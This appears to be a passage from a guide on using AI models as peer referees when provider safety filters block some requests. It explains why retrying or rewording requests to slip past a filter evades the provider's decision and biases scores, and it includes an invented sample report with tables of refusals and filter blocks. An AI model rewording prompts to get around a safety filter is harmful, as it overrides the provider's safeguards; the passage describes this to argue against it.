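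Retrying or rewording a request until the filter lets it through is different, because the aim is to get around the provider's decision. Even if the operator is sure that the paper is harmless, the provider can't see the operator's intentions and may have chosen to accept some mistaken refusals. The Stack quotes Anthropic's statement of 30 June 2026 that it set Fable 5's classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were "likely benign". A legitimate purpose therefore doesn't justify evading the filter, but the operator can apply for trusted access, use a standby or report a suspected false positive to the provider.

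Repeated attempts can also distort the result. Suppose a referee writes a detailed review in half of its runs, finds a serious flaw and gives the paper a 3. In the other half, it writes a superficial review and gives a 7, so its average is 5. The filter stops 80% of the detailed reviews, because they discuss the dangerous method, and 20% of the superficial ones. Out of 100 runs, 10 detailed and 40 superficial reviews get through, with an average score of

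(10 × 3 + 40 × 7) / 50 = 6.2

An operator who keeps trying will eventually get a score, which will be 1.2 points too high on average. With a single planned run per paper, the scores would have the same bias, but half of the papers would have no score, so readers could see the problem in the wide worst-case bounds. Repeated attempts fill the gaps with biased scores, and readers lose that sign of the problem. If the operator also rewords the request, the referee scores that paper under different instructions from the others.

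Removing unnecessary detail does not evade a filter in this way if the operator decides what to remove before the first request and actually leaves it out, because the filter can still assess everything the model receives. If the filter blocks the shortened paper as well, the operator should use the standby rather than keep editing. The operator can retry technical failures up to the limit in the rules, since no safeguard has made a decision in those cases.

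### A sample report

This report is invented. Five AI referees from different companies, A to E, decided which of 40 manuscripts to accept for a workshop. Twelve of the manuscripts were about dangerous pathogens.

The operator fixed the rules before opening any scores. Each referee voted to accept or reject, and three matching votes decided a paper. Refusals, partial verdicts and fallback answers did not count as votes. The operator tried each failed call up to three times but did not resend refused requests. If a paper had fewer than three matching votes, standby F, a self-hosted open-weight model, added one vote. Any paper still undecided went to a virologist.

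The table shows the final outcome of every request.

| Referee | Full verdicts | Partial verdicts | Model refusals | Filter blocks | Fallback answers | Technical failures | Papers sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 36 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| C | 38 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| D | 37 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| E | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
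| Original panel | 181 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 200 |
| Standby F | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The original panel was missing 19 of 200 votes. The gaps affected ten papers, nine of them on dangerous pathogens. Four of the ten already had three matching votes, so the operator sent only the other six to F. F refused one and voted on the other five, deciding the result for three.

| Result | Other subjects (28) | Dangerous pathogens (12) | All papers (40) |
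|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel: accepted | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Original panel: rejected | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Original panel: undecided | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Original panel: bounds on acceptances | 17 | 3–9 | 20–26 |
| With F: accepted | 17 | 4 | 21 |
| With F: rejected | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| With F: undecided | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| With F: bounds on acceptances | 17 | 4–7 | 21–24 |

If every referee had voted, the original panel would have accepted between 20 and 26 papers, or 50% to 65%. For the pathogen papers, the range is 25% to 75%, which is too wide to tell whether the panel would have accepted them more or less often than the other papers, of which it accepted 61%. The narrower bounds with F depend on treating its votes as substitutes for the missing ones. F's vote decided three papers, accepting one and rejecting two.

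The operator sent the three remaining papers to the virologist, who had not yet decided on them when the report was written.

| Paper | Votes to accept | Votes to reject | Missing votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-004 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| MS-022 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| MS-035 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The report also includes a check for changes during the review. In the pilot, A's filter had flagged one of ten pathogen papers from an earlier round. When the operator sent the same ten papers again after the review, the filter flagged seven. The provider had probably made the filter stricter in the meantime, which would explain why A gave no full verdict on nine of the twelve pathogen papers. In the next round, the operator should replace A for that whole subject.
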